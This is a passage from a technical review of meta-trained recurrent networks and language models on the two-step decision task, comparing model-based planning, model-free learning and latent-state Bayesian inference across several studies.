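A calculation shows how this could produce the model-based signature. Suppose actions A and B commonly lead to states X and Y, respectively, and the network wins in Y on the first trial. There is then a 90% chance that Y is the good state. The action that commonly leads to the good state wins 70% of the time and the other action 30%, so on the next trial B will win 66% of the time and A 34%. Over many episodes, training strengthens the tendency to choose B after a reward in Y, whichever action led there. The network therefore stays if B led there and switches if A led there by a rare transition, without needing to work out where B leads.

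The trained network showed a fully model-based profile. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, it performed at chance. Reward was the only information about which state was good, so this control confirms that the network used reward to adapt within an episode. The control does not favour planning over the alternatives, because an agent that inferred a latent state or used reward as a cue would also fail without that input.

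The researchers cautioned that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the task's state can produce the same pattern, and wrote that "we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates". Inferring the latent state and then taking the action learned for that condition would fit this description. They thought more varied training might produce something closer to planning, and pointed to earlier recurrent networks trained on random mazes that could approximate dynamic programming, a standard way to compute the best route from a model. They expected many learned procedures to fall into a "grey area" between model-free and model-based.

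Another experiment in the same work shows how closely a learned procedure can fit its training tasks. The researchers trained networks on two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown reward probabilities. In some families of bandits, the two probabilities always added to 1, so a result from one option gave information about the other. Networks trained on these families did better on them than networks trained on independent options. They did worse when the options were independent, because they had learned to rely on a relationship that no longer held. A network trained on only one set of transitions in the two-step task may likewise have learned to rely on those transitions staying the same.

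### The 2018 experiment

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and co-authors, 2018) used the method to propose a theory of the brain in which dopamine carries a reward prediction error that slowly adjusts connections in the prefrontal cortex and the areas connected to it. This network then learns quickly through its own activity, as a meta-trained agent does. If the theory is right, the brain's model-based control could come from model-free training, and disrupting dopamine signals while an animal first learns the two-step task should make model-based choices less likely to develop.

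They again used 48 LSTM units and advantage actor-critic, but took the task from an experiment on rats. The main change was that the good state could now switch during an episode:

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Common and rare transitions | 75% and 25% | 80% and 20% |
| Reward in the good and poor states | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% |
| When the good state can change | Between episodes | On any trial, with a 2.5% chance |
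| Trials per episode | 10 | 100 |
| Do the transition probabilities change? | Never | Never |

They used eight networks that differed only in their random seeds. They trained each one for 10,000 episodes, or a million trials, then froze its weights and tested it on 300 more episodes. They made minor adjustments to the settings so that the networks would learn the tasks, but did not tune the settings to match animal data.

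The networks' stay probabilities followed the same model-based pattern as in 2016 and resembled those of six rats. Unlike the people in Daw and colleagues' original experiment, the networks showed no sign of a model-free contribution.

Stay probabilities alone are weak evidence on this reward schedule. The false interaction that Akam and colleagues found is a greater risk here than in their reduced task, because each type of trial is nine times as likely after a correct first choice as after an incorrect one, or the reverse. In their task the ratio was four to one.

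An agent can show a perfect model-based choice pattern even if it ignores the last trial completely. For example, it might have learned enough from earlier trials to repeat a correct first choice 90% of the time and an incorrect one 40% of the time. While the good state remains the same, this agent would repeat its first choice after 89% of rewarded common trials and 89% of unrewarded rare trials, but after only 60% of unrewarded common and rewarded rare trials.

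Wang and colleagues' second analysis is more informative because it covers several past trials. They used a regression to estimate how each combination of reward and transition on each of the previous five trials affected the current choice. The networks' results resembled those of 21 rats. Wang and colleagues state that this pattern rules out an alternative, model-free mechanism. Reward-as-cue, which responds only to the most recent trial, fits that description. The analysis also helps with the problem of correct choices, because the regression includes the earlier trials that taught the agent which choice was correct.

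However, the regression does not rule out latent-state inference, in which the influence of past trials also fades gradually.

### The prediction errors

For the third analysis, Wang and colleagues looked at the network's value estimates as well as its choices. At each step they calculated the network's reward prediction error from its output V:

δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

Wang and colleagues compared these errors with those of two reference algorithms, one model-free and one model-based, as Daw and colleagues had done with human brain scans. Both algorithms received the same sequence of trials as the network.

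The network's errors closely followed the model-based ones (r² = 0.89). Because model-free and model-based errors are correlated, the researchers removed the part of the model-free errors that the model-based errors could predict. The remainder had essentially no relation to the network's errors (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷). This analysis used 30 test episodes from one of the eight networks.

The comparison provides good evidence against ordinary model-free learning in the network's activity, but the Methods section describes a detail that limits what else it can show. Daw and colleagues' model-based algorithm learned a separate value for each second-stage option from its own rewards. Wang and colleagues replaced this part because it is not the best way to do their version of the task. Their reference instead tracked a hidden variable, H, for which of the two states was currently good. It updated its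 belief about H after every outcome, using the true structure of the task, and the expected reward in each state came from that belief:

Expected reward in X = p(H) × 0.9 + (1 − p(H)) × 0.1

Expected reward in Y = (1 − p(H)) × 0.9 + p(H) × 0.1

Here p(H) is the probability that X is the good state. The "model-based" reference therefore both inferred the hidden condition and planned with the transition probabilities. The network's errors could match the reference's even if the network only inferred the condition and used a learned, fixed rule instead of planning.

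For example, suppose p(H) is 0.12 after a reward in Y. The expected reward is about 0.20 in X and 0.80 in Y. The reference weights these by the transition probabilities and gets 0.68 for B and 0.32 for A. If it chooses B, its prediction error, ignoring the discount, is 0.80 − 0.68 = +0.12 if it arrives in Y and 0.20 − 0.68 = −0.48 if it arrives in X.

A second agent could have the same belief but follow a fixed rule to choose B whenever Y is probably good, without ever calculating where B leads. Over a million training trials, the algorithm has moved this agent's value estimate towards the average reward that follows a belief of 0.12. That average is also 0.68, so the agent's prediction errors on reaching Y and X are again +0.12 and −0.48. Because these errors match the first agent's, a regression cannot distinguish the two.

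The prediction errors therefore suggest that the network's value estimates follow the hidden reward condition, as they would in either of these agents. To test whether the network also plans, the researchers would have needed a task in which the two agents make different predictions, such as one with transitions that were not in the network's training.

Another experiment in the 2018 paper makes latent-state inference more plausible. Wang and colleagues trained the same type of network on a task from a study of monkeys. A target appears on the left or right, and the agent has to look at it. Only one target is rewarded at a time, and the rewarded target sometimes switches. After the network experienced a switch at one target, its prediction error for the other target also changed, before it had received any new reward there. The network's activity at the start of a trial fell into two clusters,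 depending on which target was currently rewarded, and jumped from one cluster to the other after a switch.

This task requires no planning because the target determines which action is required. Training still produced a representation of the hidden condition and prediction errors that reflected it. Wang and colleagues describe both this task and their two-step task as alternating between two versions that could each become familiar. The same training could plausibly have produced a similar representation in the two-step network, with a learned action for each version.

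### Adding a long-term memory

Ordinary meta-trained agents lose their record of one episode when the next begins. Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Been There, Done That*, gave an LSTM agent a memory that it could search. The agent saves its LSTM state together with a cue, such as a string of binary digits. When it meets a similar cue again, it retrieves the saved state and adds it to its current one:

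new state = i × input + f × previous state + r × retrieved state

The gates i, f and r are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. The first two are standard in an LSTM, and Ritter and colleagues added r to control how much of the old memory enters the current state.

The companion paper *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a test of the agent on a two-step task in which some trials remind it of an earlier one, based on an experiment that Vikbladh, Shohamy and Daw had run on people. Common transitions happen 90% of the time. One second-stage state gives reward with 90% probability and the other with 10%, and these probabilities have a 10% chance of swapping on each trial. The first 50 trials of each episode have no reminders. On each of the next 50, the agent sees the cue from one of the first 50 trials before it makes its first choice. If it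 then reaches the same second-stage state as on that earlier trial, it gets the same reward. If it reaches the other state, the reward depends on that state's current probability.

Suppose the agent chose A on trial 10, made a rare transition to Y and won. On trial 60 it sees the cue from that trial. A visit to Y now guarantees a reward, and B leads to Y 90% of the time, so the agent should choose B. Ritter and colleagues call this episodic model-based choice. An episodic model-free agent would repeat A, because A was the rewarded action on trial 10. The agent could also ignore the cue and rely on the most recent trials, in a model-based or model-free way. Ritter and colleagues call these strategies incremental.

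The agent trained for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials and was tested on 500 more episodes with its weights frozen. It earned more reward on trials with reminders than on those without (p < 10⁻¹⁰). On trials with reminders, it also earned more than an agent whose memory gate was held shut (p < 10⁻¹⁶).

The agent's choices showed a model-based pattern with respect to both the previous trial and the remembered one. Without reminders, whether the agent repeated its previous choice depended on the interaction between that trial's reward and transition (F = 9,134). With reminders, whether it repeated the choice from the remembered trial depended strongly on the same interaction in that trial (F = 5,975). The most recent trial still had an effect, but a weaker one (F = 295). Ritter and colleagues note that relying on it no longer brought any benefit.

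The episodic result avoids one of the problems with ordinary stay probabilities. Ritter and colleagues kept each remembered trial at least 25 trials away from its reminder. Because the good state had a 10% chance of changing on every trial, which state was good at the reminder was almost unrelated to which was good on the earlier trial (a correlation of about 0.004). Whether the earlier choice was correct therefore barely predicted which choice was correct at the reminder and could not create much of a false interaction, so the agent must have been using what it retrieved.

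However, it could use the retrieved information without planning. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so four learned responses are enough:

| What the agent retrieves | What it should choose |
|---|---|
| Reward in X | A |
| No reward in X | B |
| Reward in Y | B |
| No reward in Y | A |

This is the reward-as-cue strategy applied to a remembered trial instead of the last one. In the 2018 experiment without long-term memory, the influence of older trials on choices was evidence against reward-as-cue. That evidence is not available here, because only one earlier trial determines the guaranteed reward. Ritter and colleagues interpret the result as model-based reasoning about a retrieved memory, but their test cannot distinguish such reasoning from the use of a table of four responses.

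They also fitted a choice model that gave each of the four strategies its own weight. All but the episodic model-free strategy contributed, which is the same combination Vikbladh and colleagues had found in people. The model-free contribution from the most recent trials is surprising, since Wang and colleagues' network looked purely model-based. It could be real or could come from the fitting method. The four strategies did not include latent-state inference, and a fitted mixture can give weight to model-free control when none of its components quite matches the agent's actual strategy, as with Feher da Silva and Hare's simulated planners.

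Ritter and colleagues also measured how open the memory gate was. It was more open on trials with reminders, and most open at the first stage, where the memory could help the agent choose. It was slightly more open when the agent chose correctly (0.365 on average) than when it chose incorrectly (0.358). Because this difference was so small, the researchers think other processes may also control how the agent uses its memories.

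### Adding a penalty on complicated behaviour

People's choices on the two-step task often look like a mixture of model-based and model-free control. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an agent produces this mixture because its training rewards simplicity as well as success. It consists of two recurrent networks that receive the same inputs. One produces a default policy, π₀, which is a set of probabilities for the possible actions. The other produces the control policy, π, which determines what the agent actually does. Training maximises

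expected reward − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

The first penalty, L(π₀), measures how complicated the default policy is. The researchers impose it by adding noise to the default network's weights and favouring weights that tolerate a lot of noise and therefore carry less information. The second penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the control policy departs from the default. This divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The parameter λ sets the size of the penalties relative to reward. The objective comes from minimum description length, the idea that the best account of some data, in this case the agent's own behaviour, is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down.

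In this version of the two-step task, the reward probabilities change over time, and the agent has to infer them. The common and rare transitions also swap occasionally, and a cue indicates which arrangement applies.

With some settings of the penalties, the control policy showed the model-based pattern and the default policy showed the model-free one, as dual-system theories propose. Because the control policy chooses the actions, the agent's behaviour looked model-based. When the researchers disabled the control network, behaviour shifted away from that pattern. With most of the settings they tried, though, the agent's choices showed a mixture of the two patterns.

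The penalty on departing from the default helps explain how a mixture can arise. For a single choice between actions with known values Q, and with λ now standing for the weight on this penalty alone, the best control policy satisfies

log-odds of A = default log-odds of A + [Q(A) − Q(B)] / λ

Suppose the default policy is simply 60% likely to repeat a rewarded choice and 40% likely to repeat an unrewarded one. Suppose also that the better action is worth 0.36 more than the other, as in the prediction-error example. The formula gives these stay probabilities:

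| Last trial | Weak penalty (λ = 0.25) | Strong penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 86% | 68% |
| Common transition, no reward | 14% | 32% |
| Rare transition, reward | 26% | 51% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 74% | 49% |

The agent looks mostly model-based with a weak penalty, but with a strong one, reward has a large effect of its own and the result resembles the human mixture. This match to human data only modestly supports the theory, because the researchers choose the sizes of the penalties and different sizes give different patterns.

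The agent also shows why a choice pattern is not enough to infer a learning algorithm. Its default network's choices can look model-free, but the network learns by imitating the control network. Its weights change to reduce the mismatch between the default policy and the control policy, not in response to reward prediction errors. Because of the simplicity penalty, it imitates only part of the control network's behavior, and at some settings that part looks like model-free learning.

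Moskovitz and colleagues also gave the agent a test from habit research, in which it learned to press a lever for reward and then received the reward whether it pressed or not. The longer the agent had trained, the longer it went on pressing, as animals do. With long training, pressing becomes part of the default policy, and the control policy then incurs a penalty for stopping. Removing the default policy reduced the effect. This test comes closer to measuring goal-directed control than the two-step score does, because it tests whether behaviour depends on what an action brings about. It does not test the other condition, that behaviour depends on the outcome's present value, because the reward never loses its value.

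Because the transitions swap in their two-step task, the agent needs more than one rule for each good state, but the cue makes the task much easier. It shows the agent the current arrangement, so the agent only has to infer which state is good and could learn four responses, one for each combination of arrangement and good state. A stronger test would use an arrangement the agent had not practised, and let it see where the actions lead before it could earn any reward under that arrangement.

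Moskovitz and colleagues, citing Akam and colleagues, accept that choices that look model-based on the two-step task are hard to interpret. They respond that the 2018 experiment had already shown "genuinely model-based computations" in recurrent networks under comparable conditions. That is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. The 2018 networks were trained and tested on a single set of transitions, and the reference agent that matched their prediction errors both inferred the hidden condition and planned. An agent that made the same inference and then followed a learned rule would have matched the reference agent too.

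## Analyses of what the trained networks compute

An experimenter can see which option an animal takes, but not how close it came to taking the other one. This is much of why planning and latent-state inference are hard to tell apart in choice data. A trained network, however, outputs a probability for each action on every trial, and researchers can record all of its internal activity. Two studies of agents meta-trained on the two-step task have used this information, and both found a closer match to latent-state inference than to standard model-based learning.

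Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, first represented the network's activity on each trial as a point, with each unit's activity as one coordinate. The points fell into groups according to which second-stage state the network had reached and whether it had won. Within each group, the points formed a curve, and a point's position along the curve roughly corresponded to the network's probability of choosing each action.

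Some of this grouping is unsurprising, because agents of this kind receive the state and the reward as inputs. The curves are more informative, because a reward-as-cue agent with frozen weights would need only four points, one for each outcome of the last trial. The spread of points along each curve suggests that the activity also carries information from earlier trials, as a belief about the hidden condition would. However, pure latent-state inference needs only one line, running from "X is certainly good" to "Y is certainly good", because the belief does not record whether the latest evidence was a reward in X or a missing reward in Y. The networks kept that distinction in what Li and Mattar call an "augmented" latent-state representation.

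Li and Mattar then fitted four types of strategy to the networks' action probabilities: model-free, reward-as-cue, model-based and latent-state. The model-based and latent-state strategies fitted best, but in a trial-by-trial comparison, only the latent-state predictions were consistent with the networks' action probabilities. This match became closer with more training. The work is a conference abstract and does not report effect sizes, so the stronger evidence comes from a later study.

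### Phase portraits

Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, mainly set out to describe animals and people. They fitted very small recurrent networks, often with only one to four units, to each individual's choices and then studied how the fitted networks worked. Their graphical method applies to any agent with known action probabilities:

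1. On each trial t, calculate the log-odds of choosing A over B, called the logit: L(t) = log[P(A) / P(B)]. It is 0 when the agent is indifferent, positive when it prefers A and negative when it prefers B.
2. Calculate how much the trial changed this preference: ΔL(t) = L(t+1) − L(t).
3. Plot ΔL against L, with one point per trial, and colour each point by what happened on that trial, such as a reward in X.

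The result is a phase portrait. A point above zero means the trial moved the agent's preference towards A. Where the points for one type of event cross zero, that event leaves the preference unchanged, and if the event keeps recurring, the preference will usually settle at that value.

Different strategies produce different shapes. For a Bayesian observer that believes X is the good state with probability b, the logit is

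L = β(2b − 1)

and b changes by Bayes' rule, with an allowance for the chance that the good state has swapped. The simplest model-based learner in the study also keeps a single number. This is the value of X, and the value of Y is always its negative. After a visit to X, the learner moves V(X) towards the reward by a fraction α of the prediction error. It then combines the two values with the transition probabilities, which gives a logit proportional to V(X). Each event therefore has its own straight line:

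ΔL = α(L\* − L)

Here L\* is the value the preference moves towards after the event. It is the strongest possible preference for A after a reward in X, the strongest possible preference for B after a reward in Y, and 0 after a missing reward in either state.

The table compares the two strategies when the good state gives a reward 80% of the time, the poor state gives one 20% of the time, and the states swap roles with probability 2.5% per trial. The observer has β = 5. The model-based learner has α = 0.5, and its logit can range from −5 to 5.

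| Logit before the trial | Bayesian, reward in X | Model-based, reward in X | Bayesian, no reward in X | Model-based, no reward in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (chooses A 2% of the time) | +2.17 | +4.50 | −0.49 | +2.00 |
| 0 (chooses A 50% of the time) | +2.85 | +2.50 | −2.85 | 0 |
| +4 (chooses A 98% of the time) | +0.49 | +0.50 | −2.17 | −2.00 |

The learner and the Bayesian observer differ most clearly in how they respond to a surprising reward. A learner that strongly prefers B has a low value for X, so a reward in X produces a large prediction error and a large change in preference. A Bayesian observer with the same preference is nearly sure that Y is the good state, so it treats one reward in X as probably due to chance. When its preference for B is most extreme, at a logit of about −4.7, a reward in X changes the logit by only 1.1. The observer's changes are largest at moderate preferences,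 so its points form an arch.

The observer and the model-based learner also respond differently to a missing reward. For the observer, no reward in X has exactly the same effect as a reward in Y. The model-based learner instead becomes more indifferent between A and B. If it preferred B, no reward in X therefore moves it towards A. This odd result occurs because the learner stores one number for both states.

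A planner with a separate value for each state avoids that oddity, but the logit no longer determines how much its preference will change. For example, the planner is indifferent between X and Y whether it values both at 0.8 or both at 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward in X raises the value of X by 0.1 in the first case and by 0.4 in the second. The planner's portrait is therefore a band instead of a line, though the largest changes still follow the most surprising outcomes.

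### The trained agent's portrait

Li and colleagues trained an agent using the same network size, training algorithm and fixed transitions as Wang and colleagues used in 2018. The rewards followed the schedule used for the table above. Each trial had three time steps, so that the agent received information about states, rewards and actions at different moments, and the agent lost 0.1 points for acting at the wrong time step.

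Li and colleagues trained and analysed five agents that differed in their random seeds. The agents earned an average of 0.64 rewards per trial. Random choice earns 0.5, and an oracle that always knows the correct action earns 0.68, so the agents must have chosen correctly on about 89% of trials.

The researchers then fitted three models to the agent's behaviour: a Bayesian observer, a model-based learner that stores one value, and a model-based learner that stores two. The agent's portrait resembled the Bayesian observer's and differed from those of both model-based learners.

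The agent did not match the observer perfectly. At a given logit, the same event could change the agent's preference by slightly different amounts, so its portrait contained bundles of parallel curves where the observer's had single curves. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "history effect", in which traces of the specific sequence of past inputs distort the inference. This is consistent with the 2022 finding that the activity encodes more than a belief. A planner with two stored values could also produce this spread, so the evidence for Bayesian inference comes from the shape of the curves.

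The result also depends on how long the agent trains. Before training converged, the agent's representations differed substantially from those of every known cognitive model.

Li and colleagues present their result as an alternative to the model-based interpretation of these agents. It does count against a learner that stores values for the second-stage states and corrects them with prediction errors. It doesn't count against an agent that infers the hidden condition and then plans, like the reference algorithm in the 2018 analysis. With rewards and transitions both at 80% and 20%, the difference in value between A and B for such an agent is

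0.6 × 0.6 × (2b − 1) = 0.36(2b − 1)

The Bayesian observer's preference is also proportional to 2b − 1, and the fitted β absorbs the difference in scale. The two agents therefore have identical phase portraits as long as the transitions stay fixed, but this does not settle whether either one is a planner.

Five agents with one architecture are also a narrow sample. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) found that recurrent networks with different activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output, solved the same cognitive tasks in qualitatively different ways. They also behaved differently on inputs outside their training. Other kinds of network may therefore solve the two-step task differently from an LSTM.

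### The comparison with animals

The agent's dynamics did not resemble those of animals on the same task. Li and colleagues used data from four rats (33,957 trials) and ten mice (133,974 trials) on versions with fixed transitions. For a Bayesian observer, a reward in state Y favours action B, whichever action led there. In the networks fitted to the rats, a reward after a rare transition instead moved the preference towards indifference. Several rats and mice showed this effect, and none of the classical models the researchers tried could produce it. The effect was stronger in animals that performed better (ρ = 0.62, p = 0.008), so it is unlikely to be noise.

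The small networks also predicted the animals' choices better than ideal Bayesian observers did, which suggests that the animals' behaviour is not optimal. This complicates the 2018 theory of the prefrontal cortex, because trained networks resemble rats overall but differ from them in the finer dynamics.

One possible reason the agents differ from rats is that they face fewer constraints than a brain does. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* describes recurrent networks trained on a different task, which people also performed. Without constraints, the networks adopted an optimal strategy that differed from people's. Adding a processing bottleneck and limits on working memory changed the networks' strategies, and the network with all the constraints inferred from people's behaviour matched people best. A meta-trained agent with similar limits might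 resemble rats more closely on the two-step task.

### Why training should produce a belief state

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect Bayesian behaviour from these agents. The argument starts from how meta-training generates data. Each episode has a randomly drawn hidden condition, and the network observes only the events that follow from it.

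Among 1,000 training episodes in which the first trial ends in Y, Y is the good state in about 500. With the 80% and 20% reward probabilities used above, the first trial is rewarded in about 400 of those episodes and in about 100 of the other 500, where X is the good state. Y is therefore the good state in 80% of the 500 episodes that begin with a reward in Y, which is the probability that Bayes' rule gives. A network trained to do well after such a start learns from examples that already have the right proportions, so it doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule explicitly.

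Ortega and colleagues derive this formally for prediction. If training penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, the best possible predictor is

P(next event | past) = Σ P(condition | past) × P(next event | condition, past)

where the sum runs over all the hidden conditions. In other words, the network should average the predictions for each condition, weighted by how probable that condition now is. To do so it needs to remember only a summary of the past that is sufficient for those probabilities. Ortega and colleagues extend the approach to agents that act, and describe them as behaving "as if" they had a probabilistic model.

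For the two-step task, the required summary is the belief b. A visit to X is as informative as a visit to Y, because a missing reward in one state is the same evidence as a reward in the other. The agent therefore never needs to choose an action just to gain information, and its best policy is to follow the latent-state rule that Akam and colleagues programmed by hand. This would explain why more training brought the networks closer to that rule.

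*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states two of the conditions for this prediction: the network must be expressive enough to represent the Bayesian solution, and meta-training must fully converge. Li and colleagues found unfamiliar representations partway through training, which is consistent with the convergence condition.

Alver and Precup reach a similar conclusion by treating meta-training as a partially observable problem. The environment's full state includes the current task, which the agent cannot observe, so the best it can do is act on a belief about which task it faces. In their account, the recurrent layer updates this belief and the output layer uses it to choose an action.

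They tested this by comparing an ordinary meta-trained agent with one whose memory they erased after each episode. From the second episode on, they told the agent with erased memory which task it was in. One test was a two-armed bandit in which only one arm ever gave rewards. Both agents guessed on the first pull and then chose the rewarding arm, averaging 9.5 rewards in 10 pulls. In the other test, the goal was at the left or right end of a corridor. Both agents searched for it on the first attempt and went straight to it on the second.

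The matching performance shows that knowing the task's identity is enough to behave like the ordinary agent. It is weaker evidence that the agent's activity represents a belief, because any agent that solved these tasks well would perform the same. Both tasks can also be completely identified during the first episode, so they do not test the gradual updating that the two-step task requires.

Alver and Precup use their account to explain why the 2016 network looked model-based. An exact belief update uses the probabilities of transitions, observations and rewards, so they argue that the network must have modelled all three. This argument is too strong for the two-step task. Suppose the agent chooses A, reaches Y and wins. The updated weights on the two conditions are

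X is good: b × P(Y|A) × 0.2

Y is good: (1 − b) × P(Y|A) × 0.8

P(Y|A) is a factor in both weights, so it cancels when the agent normalizes them into probabilities. The agent can therefore hold a perfectly accurate belief about which state is good without representing where its actions lead. It needs to capture only how often each state gives a reward and how often the two states swap reward probabilities.

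### Bayesian behaviour without a tidy belief

An agent can make the same choices as a Bayesian agent without storing its belief in a compact form. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory that meta-training leads agents to behave Bayes-optimally, using prediction tasks and bandits. The meta-trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and each could approximately simulate the other.

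The simulation test is stricter than decoding, which checks only whether researchers can read a belief out of the agent's activity. In the simulation test, researchers train one small network to translate the agent's internal states into Bayesian beliefs and another to translate Bayesian beliefs into internal states. They then check whether the translated states change correctly after each event and whether acting on them earns as much reward. If both translations pass, the agent and the Bayesian model are computationally equivalent.

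Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) read the 2020 results less favourably in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They note that the agents' representations were not equivalent to the most compact Bayesian ones, probably because several internal states corresponded to the same belief. The parallel curves in the two-step agents may have a similar cause, since agents with the same preference but different histories respond slightly differently to the same event.

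Kuo and colleagues extended the test to six classes of task. One is a bandit whose arms switch between hidden reward states, a task closely related to the two-step task. They compared ordinary meta-trained agents with agents that had an added module for predicting the next observation and reward. This module is trained on prediction and compresses the past into a small set of numbers. The part of the agent that chooses actions is trained on reward and receives only those numbers as input.

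The agents with the predictive module had internal states closer to the true beliefs, even on tasks where both kinds of agent chose optimally. They also generalised better. The difference affected behaviour most when agents had to seek information. In one such task, ten arms pay 1 or 5 points, and an eleventh pays at most 1 but reveals which of the others pays 5. Only the agents with the predictive module learned the optimal policy on such tasks.

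Near-optimal choices on the two-step task cannot show how neatly a network represents its belief. Phase portraits have the same limitation, because they use only the network's output. Recordings of the network's activity are better evidence, but changing that activity directly would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could alter it to match a different belief and test whether the network's next choices and its responses to later rewards change as that belief predicts.

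### Wider families of tasks

The most important limit on the two-step results is that the transition probabilities are fixed. If the common and rare transitions can also change, P(Y|A) no longer cancels, and an accurate belief has to include where the actions lead.

Suppose an agent begins an episode without knowing which state is good or which action commonly leads to it. It chooses A, reaches Y and wins. With the 80% and 20% probabilities, its beliefs become:

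| Hidden condition | Probability | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| A usually leads to X, and X is good | 4% | A |
| A usually leads to X, and Y is good | 16% | B |
| A usually leads to Y, and X is good | 16% | B |
| A usually leads to Y, and Y is good | 64% | A |

A now has a 68% chance of being the better action, so the agent should repeat it. An agent trained only on tasks where A usually leads to X should switch to B after the same event. Training on a wider family of tasks would therefore reward the network for learning about transitions, and its early choices could show whether it had learned about them.

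Networks with four units best predicted the choices of 17 mice whose task included transition reversals, while networks with two units did best for the rats, whose transitions were fixed. The mice may have been tracking the transitions as well as the rewards. But some of the extra units could reflect movement habits, which the classical models for that apparatus also include.

Exact inference is impractical for much larger task families, and *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that complex environments require approximations. It contrasts the implicit beliefs of recurrent agents with VariBAD, which trains an explicit representation of the agent's uncertainty about its task. Designers of systems like VariBAD build in the kind of belief that researchers had to look for in the two-step networks. *Meta-Learning and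 Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, treats VariBAD as a landmark in the work leading to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent.

Ordinary recurrent agents have often struggled with wider families of tasks. Alver and Precup list several cases from other groups, including a simulated ant robot that was trained to walk forwards and could not walk backwards, and a memory-based agent that did about as well as random choice on Alchemy, a benchmark with a complex hidden structure that changes between episodes. They argue that these agents could not form accurate beliefs about their tasks. That explanation fits the theory, but they offered it after the failures, and an agent that had not learned the necessary skills would fail in the same way.

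## Prompting language models with the two-step task

To give a language model the two-step task, researchers write it out as a story and ask the model to choose what to do next. They don't train the model on the task, and its weights stay fixed, like those of the meta-trained agents during testing, so it can learn which options are rewarded only from the record of past trials in its prompt. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022; journal version 2023), Binz and Schulz found the model-based signature in GPT-3's choices. Later models have scored several times higher than people on this measure. A weakness of the usual prompt is that it labels each first choice with the name of the planet it normally leads to, so a model can score highly just by choosing the planet where it last found treasure.

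### How the task becomes text

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, reused this method in a benchmark of seven psychology experiments, and their appendix contains the whole prompt. It has four parts:

1. **Story.** The model is visiting other planets to look for treasure. On each planet it can trade with one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure change over time. Its goal is to collect as much treasure as possible.
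2. **Record.** One line for each past day gives the spaceship boarded, the planet reached, the alien chosen and the result, which is either treasure or junk.
3. **First choice.** The model has to pick the spaceship to planet X or the spaceship to planet Y.
4. **Second choice.** A program draws the destination, with a 70% chance that the ship reaches the planet it is named after. The program adds the arrival to the text, and the model picks an alien.

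The prompt ends partway through the answer, for example after the word "Alien", so the model's next word is its choice. Both teams set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero, so it gives its most likely answer. The program then adds the day's events to the record and sends the longer prompt for the next day. Researchers can instead keep the earlier trials in a running chat. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), a study of other choice tasks, treats the running chat and the reprinted record as separate conditions.

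Coda-Forno and colleagues' example prompt is for the fifth day. Its record contains these four trips:

| Day | Ship | Planet reached | Alien | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days ago | Y | Y | J | Treasure |
| 3 days ago | Y | X | D | Treasure |
| 2 days ago | Y | Y | J | Junk |
| 1 day ago | Y | X | D | Treasure |

A model-free learner would board ship Y again, because three of its four trips ended in treasure. A planner would instead board ship X, because both visits to planet X ended in treasure, compared with one of two visits to planet Y.

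The prompt does not give the 70% and 30% odds or mention that ships sometimes go to the wrong planet, so this can be inferred only from the record. However, the ships' names indicate their usual destinations, which people in the original task had to find out for themselves.

### GPT-3

Binz and Schulz ran 200 simulations of 20 days each with the most powerful GPT-3 model then available through OpenAI's public interface. After finding treasure, GPT-3 was less likely to repeat its first choice if the transition had been rare (t(1982) = −6.16, p < 0.001). After finding junk, it was more likely to repeat that choice if the transition had been rare (t(1814) = 2.33, p = 0.01). Both effects are expected of a model-based agent, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 "relies on a deliberate model-based approach".

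Some of their other experiments make this conclusion surprising. GPT-3 gave the intuitive wrong answer to all three questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to check their first thought, and Binz and Schulz noted this conflict themselves. They also told GPT-3 how three substances in wine casks affected one another, and its predictions stayed the same when they reversed one of the causal links. A system that deliberately used a model of its environment should have done better on both.

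The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply 1,984 trials with treasure and 1,816 with junk, a total of 3,800, or 19 choices to stay or switch in each of 200 runs. Binz and Schulz therefore seem to have pooled all the runs and counted every trial as an independent observation. By these totals, GPT-3 found treasure on about 52% of these days, compared with about 50% expected from random choices.

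Trials from the same run are not independent. They share the same aliens, and each prompt contains nearly all of the previous one. If a run contributes m trials and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average is larger than the pooled test assumes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Each run contributed about 10 trials with treasure. In the extreme case of ρ = 1, these 10 trials would contain no more information than one, and the first t value would shrink from −6.16 to about −1.96, roughly the usual threshold for significance. The first result is therefore very likely to be real.

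The second result is much more fragile, because with about nine junk trials per run, a correlation of only 0.05 would bring t below 1.96. The reported p value of 0.01 corresponds to a one-sided test, and the two-sided value is 0.02.

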